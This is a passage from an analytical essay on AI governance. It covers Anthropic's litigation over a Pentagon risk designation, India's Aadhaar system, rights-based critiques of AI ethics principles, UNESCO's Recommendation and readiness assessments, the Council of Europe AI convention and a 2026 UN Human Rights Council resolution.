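The dispute is still in court. The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases (Wiley Connect, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Anthropic won the first in August 2026, when District Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the designation was unlawful and that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic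 blacklist*, 2026).

The company lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Two of the three judges found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case is about how the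 government may treat a supplier, so Anthropic could win without any court ruling on whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance.

### Aadhaar

Ramos calls for a prohibition of mass surveillance, but in the same essay she presents India's Aadhaar identity system, together with the country's digital payment network, as a useful model of technology that meets people's everyday needs on a large scale. Aadhaar is one of the largest biometric databases in the world. It has given more than a billion people a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph.

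Defenders of India's biometric ID system have a good case. Many poor Indians used to have no reliable proof of identity, which made it hard to open a bank account or claim benefits. A fingerprint check also makes it harder for a middleman to collect food rations in someone else's name. The usual check compares one person's fingerprint with that person's own record when they ask for something, which is very different from scanning a crowd.

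Critics object on human rights grounds to both the identity checks and the database. The checks can fail when years of manual work have worn down someone's fingerprints or when a remote village loses its connection, and people with a right to food have gone home without it as a result. Critics also fear that if every bank, phone company and ministry uses the same ID number for a person, officials will be able to combine the records into a detailed picture of that person's life.

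India's Supreme Court ruled on these objections in September 2018, a year after it had recognised privacy as a fundamental right. By four votes to one, the judges upheld the core of the system. They applied a proportionality test much like the Recommendation's and allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and tax returns. But they struck down the rules requiring people to link it to their bank accounts and mobile phones, and the provision that let private companies demand it. They also cut how long the authorities could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months. The majority did not believe that the system, with these limits, would create a surveillance state. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole law, partly because of the risk of profiling. Parliament amended the law in 2019 so that banks and phone companies could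 use Aadhaar again if customers volunteered it.

Ramos does not discuss the Aadhaar ruling, although it would have helped her as an example of what she wants from public institutions. Judges and legislators set limits on a technology that the state had already introduced. The case also raises a difficulty for her proposed ban on taking data without consent, because someone who depends on subsidised rice can hardly refuse to give a fingerprint for it. Either Aadhaar would break her rule or the rule would need an exception for the welfare state.

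## Rights-based critics of AI ethics

Before UNESCO's experts wrote their first draft, a number of lawyers and campaigners already thought that "AI ethics" was the wrong place to start and wanted governments to apply human rights law instead. They complained partly about ethics washing, the use of ethical commitments to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. Ramos attacks self-regulation too, but the text she worked on is voluntary and has "ethics" in its title, so some of the criticism also applies to her.

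### The case against ethics principles

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, calls ethics the new "industry self-regulation". He describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that. The UK's data protection regulator had already ruled in 2017 that the hospital trust supplying the records had broken the law, but the ruling was not against DeepMind.

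The critics also object that companies choose the principles that are supposed to restrain them. Google's AI principles of 2018 promised "appropriate human direction and control". Amnesty International's *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019) argues that the promise covered only Google's products, on Google's own terms, and did not prevent Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Protests by employees and human rights groups seem to have stopped it. The example is a little unfair because Google began the project in 2017, before it had AI principles, but Google did not cancel it when it published them. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and it did not need any outsider's agreement to do so.

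Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, describe AI ethics as vague, an "empty vessel" that anyone can fill with the content they prefer. They accept that self-regulation sometimes works, as it did among American nuclear operators after the Three Mile Island accident, because another at any plant would have hurt the whole industry. But AI companies compete to be first to market, and a rival's scandal may even bring them customers.

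Finally, ethics principles give victims no legal claim. In 2018 the European Commission announced that it would base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply apply the Charter, which was already law. He called the result "potential fundamental rights" because nobody could go to court over a breach of the guidelines, and he thought the Commission would probably legislate only after many well-publicised violations. He was too pessimistic about the Commission, which proposed the AI Act in 2021, though the Act's first prohibitions did not apply until 2025.

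### What human rights law adds

The case of Eric Loomis shows the difference. The Wisconsin judge who sentenced him in 2013 had a risk score from COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The software's developer treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret.

A vendor with a principle of fairness might test whether COMPAS gives members of some ethnic groups higher risk scores than they deserve. Human rights law also prohibits discrimination, and courts have developed tests for it, including for rules that look neutral but hurt one group more than others. But even if the software treats every group equally, human rights law raises the further questions of whether a defendant can get a fair trial if he cannot examine the evidence, and whether his liberty should depend on how other people with similar records behaved. The answers might rule out using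 the software in sentencing at all.

The two approaches also differ in what happens after a mistake. Engineers can correct a biased model, which helps future defendants. Human rights law requires a remedy for the person already wronged, such as a new hearing or compensation, and the state must try to prevent a repetition. The state owes this remedy because it is responsible for its courts, whichever company supplied the software.

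A legal claim does not guarantee success. Loomis argued that the score violated his constitutional right to due process, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 2016. The court did require warnings about the software's weaknesses in future cases, and it had to give public reasons that other lawyers could challenge.

Yeung and colleagues add that human rights law has an established method for resolving conflicts, whereas most ethics codes either do not address them or suggest asking an ethicist. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, a government may restrict free expression only through law, for a listed purpose, and no further than necessary. The Recommendation includes much the same test in paragraph 11, so it avoids this weakness.

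But they do not think courts are enough. They propose a law that would make developers consider human rights at every stage of design, consult the people affected by high-risk systems, test those systems regularly and keep records that investigators could check. An independent regulator with powers to investigate and punish would enforce it.

### Why Ramos keeps the word "ethics"

Ramos agrees that companies should not write their own rules and that rights should be at the centre of public rules. But she does not want to replace ethics with law. In her 2025 interview, she says UNESCO should become "a moral compass", and in her view, ethics covers more than human rights.

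Ramos and the critics disagree less than readers might expect from the titles of the critics' papers. Yeung and colleagues also want "ethical AI", and argue that human rights should be the standard that defines it. Wagner told Canadian members of parliament that he tries to get people either to "do human rights and governance" or to take ethics seriously, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Chatham House, a British think tank, calls human rights and ethics complementary disciplines and says neither can substitute for the other, which is close to Ramos's view.

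Attacking the word "ethics" also carries a risk. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) warns that critics of ethics washing have begun to trivialise moral philosophy as a whole. Governments still need moral reasons for deciding which laws to pass, including laws that protect rights. Ramos can reasonably keep the word, provided nobody uses it to avoid legislation.

Wagner offers six tests for telling serious frameworks from empty ones, and the Recommendation does fairly well on them. Outsiders took part through a public consultation that drew tens of thousands of comments. The Recommendation does not let ethics replace human rights, because government delegates insisted on this. Its last paragraph clarifies how it relates to existing law by leaving states' legal obligations intact. Taking much of its content from treaties also helps it meet Wagner's test of a stable list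 of standards that can be justified.

The record is weaker on transparent decisions. UNESCO published a detailed account of the negotiation, but it is unclear who proposed the sentence on mass surveillance. The Recommendation is weakest on independent oversight, because governments report on their own progress and no outside body can order them to do better.

### A voluntary text based on rights

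Yeung and colleagues criticised the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which were founded on human rights, for being entirely voluntary and having no independent enforcement. The Recommendation, adopted two years later, is also founded on human rights, and it too is voluntary and has no independent enforcement.

This does not make the Recommendation ethics washing, because it calls for legislation, whereas a company that writes its own ethics code may hope to persuade parliament that a law is unnecessary. But a government could use the Recommendation similarly, by citing its support for the text whenever someone asked about its surveillance programme.

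Voluntary texts are also the norm internationally. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) analysed 13 AI documents that international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025, and classified only the EU's AI Act as a regulation.

When journalists pointed out in November 2021 that the agreement was not binding, UNESCO officials replied that the world "needs" it and that it was a step in the right direction, IPS reported. Ramos later gave a better answer when she said that governments were using it.

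### Readiness assessments and Chile

In the 2025 interview, Ramos says that 70 countries are carrying out "readiness assessments" and building national frameworks for AI. UNESCO launched the assessment method in December 2022, at a forum in Prague. A government works with UNESCO to examine its laws, social conditions, education and research, economy, and technical infrastructure. It also consults outside experts, and UNESCO then recommends policies. UNESCO (2025) describes the tool as "currently being implemented" in over 70 countries, so that figure includes unfinished assessments.

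UNESCO calls the assessment a diagnostic tool, and many of the problems it identifies are gaps in capacity. Kenya's assessment found that 17% of people in rural areas and 44% in towns had internet connections. Indonesia's found that the country spends only 0.2% of GDP on research and development. These figures are useful to a ministry, and exclusion from the internet can affect people's rights. But a government could improve both figures without giving anyone a way to challenge a decision made with AI.

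Chile is Ramos's main example of a legal result. She says its minister used the assessment and discovered significant gaps in the data privacy laws, and that "thanks to that process, they reformed them". Chile did publish a new data protection law in December 2024, which replaces rules from 1999 and takes effect two years after publication. The law creates an agency that can fine organisations for misusing personal data, and it gives people rights over automated decisions. Rights-based critics ask for this kind of protection, in which organisations have a duty, an agency enforces it and individuals can complain.

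The timing does not fit her explanation well. Chile's government sent the bill to Congress in March 2017, more than four years before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation and almost six before it launched the assessment. The assessment may have helped a slow bill pass, but it cannot have revealed the need for one. UNESCO's summary of its findings in Chile also stresses a different problem, poor coordination between ministries on data quality and sharing. UNESCO found no policies on AI and the environment, and little information on how technology affected children, women and sexual minorities.

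There seems to be no independent study of whether countries protect rights better after an assessment. Such a study would be difficult because governments that volunteer may already be more interested in reform. It could at least compare UNESCO's recommendations with what each government did, and check whether people had won any cases or complaints under the new rules.

A country can do well on AI readiness indicators while its people have little protection from the state, as in El Salvador. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the country has completed an assessment, and that its data protection and cybersecurity laws help to make it a regional leader on readiness indicators. But under a state of emergency in force since March 2022, the government has suspended basic legal protections and detained more than 80,000 people, many without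 good evidence, according to human rights groups. Critics of the data protection law also fear that officials could use its right to deletion against journalists. None of this means that the assessment got its facts wrong.

Ramos may have been willing to accept that limitation. In the same interview, she says of her earlier work on racism that she did not want to document wrongdoing country by country, because that turns into finger-pointing. She preferred to measure governments' laws, institutions and commitment, or "effort and intention, not just quantity of harm". That approach probably persuades more governments to take part, but a human rights court has to decide whether a government harmed a particular person.

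### Are human rights too narrow?

Some philosophers object to the rights-based approach. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, doubts that any single concept, including human rights, can be the key to the ethics of AI. AI damages the environment in ways that go beyond its effects on people. Some important values, such as mercy and solidarity, are also not things anyone has a right to. For example, a judge does something good by showing mercy, even though the defendant has no right to it.

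Tasioulas also denies that ethics means non-binding rules, because whether to pass a law and how to enforce it are themselves ethical questions. On his view, companies made ethics look weak by narrowing it to suit their interests, and the critics were wrong to accept the narrow version.

The Recommendation's wider values answer part of this objection. They include separate values for the environment and ecosystems and for solidarity between people. Human rights law has moved in the same direction, since the UN General Assembly recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in July 2022. But that right belongs to humans, so it would not obviously help a species that nobody depends on, whereas ecosystems are also among the Recommendation's values.

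Including more values has a drawback, though. Wagner had complained that a list of principles by the EU's ethics advisers added sustainability, which he considered unrelated to fundamental rights, but left out freedom of assembly. A long list lets a government emphasise the easy items. It can plant trees around a data centre and say it is following the Recommendation, even if police use the computers inside to track protesters. The Recommendation's stricter tests for limiting rights reduce this danger.

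### Companies, groups and cultures

The critics' strongest argument is that human rights law imposes duties, but the treaties bind only states, so the argument applies less well to the companies that build most AI. A victim may have to bring a case against a state for failing to protect them, which is little help to someone in Kenya whose complaint is about a model trained in California. The EU's AI Act and some national laws do bind companies directly. Rights can justify such laws and provide some of their content, but legislatures still have to write them.

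A second doubt is whether human rights can address harms to groups. If AI companies take most of the gains from a country's data, each citizen may lose too little to bring a case. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, concede that the language of rights does not capture every collective good or concern about fair distribution. They defend human rights as necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient.

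They may concede slightly too much. In *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) point out that human rights law already includes collective rights, such as a community's right to preserve its culture. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights also contains a right to development. In 2010 the African Commission found that Kenya had violated this right by evicting the Endorois people from their land to create a game reserve. But the decision has taken many years to carry out, and governments elsewhere still dispute the right to development.

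Ramos's concern with the half of the world that lacks adequate internet access fits this tradition, although UNESCO's text gives no group a new claim. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, goes further in its *Intervention at UNESCO on AI Governance*. It wants the UN's AI talks to produce ways to monitor and certify systems and to help countries hold suppliers accountable. It also wants these mechanisms to cover the labour and environmental harms of AI, which it says fall unequally on the global South.

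The third doubt is whether human rights are universal. *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance* rejects the criticism that they are too Western and individualistic. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that representatives of China, Chile, Lebanon and India helped to draft the Universal Declaration of 1948, and that anti-colonial movements later used human rights against Western powers. They also admit that Western governments have sometimes invoked rights selectively for political ends. That is a reason to apply rights more consistently. It would also be odd to call these rights foreign to campaigners in Chile who are demanding them.

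The Recommendation adds some evidence of agreement, because 193 states could have objected and none forced a vote. But governments cannot speak for whole cultures, and some of them benefit from a weak version of human rights. They also find it easier to agree on words such as "dignity" than on how the police may use cameras. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest treating rights as a shared minimum that communities can build on, and the Recommendation seems to include diversity among its values for a similar purpose.

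### A treaty that is not yet in force

UNESCO's members decided against a treaty on AI in 2019, but the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has since written one. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. States that join must ensure that AI used by public authorities is consistent with human rights, and that people have effective remedies when it violates those rights.

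In October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. The convention will not enter into force and bind its parties until five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

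Even then, the treaty will leave many decisions to governments. In its *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024), written while the treaty was still a draft, Amnesty International complained that each state would decide for itself whether any use of AI needed a ban. Amnesty wanted the treaty to prohibit social scoring, face recognition in public and predictive policing, among other uses. It also objected to a broad exemption for national security and to letting states choose how to deal with private companies.

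The final text kept all three features. States' declarations already show the effect on companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, but Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

The convention will bind its parties but names no prohibited use, whereas UNESCO's members agreed in the non-binding Recommendation that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. Governments seem more willing to accept a firm rule or a legal obligation than both together. The EU combined them in the AI Act, but it already had a parliament, courts and a common market through which to do so.

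### Resolution 63/15

On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. Earlier resolutions had dealt with digital technology more generally.

The resolution confirms that international law applies to the design and use of AI. It asks states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and to take appropriate measures against harm. Its preamble calls for meaningful human oversight, impact assessments and access to effective remedies. It also addresses some of the issues that critics thought a human rights approach would miss, including the environment, labour standards, cultural diversity and languages with little digital material.

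Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it "falls short in several ways". Human Rights Council resolutions are not binding, so this one cannot give a victim a new legal claim. The request to "consider" human rights is also weaker than the duties states already have under the treaties they have joined. The resolution's main use may be to make it harder for governments to argue that those treaties do not cover AI.

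The preamble cites UNESCO's work alongside the two main UN human rights covenants. Diplomats therefore treat the Recommendation as one of the sources that new standards can draw on, despite the word "ethics" in its title. This is evidence that the text has influence, but not that Ramos had a role in the resolution, which the Council adopted after she had left UNESCO.
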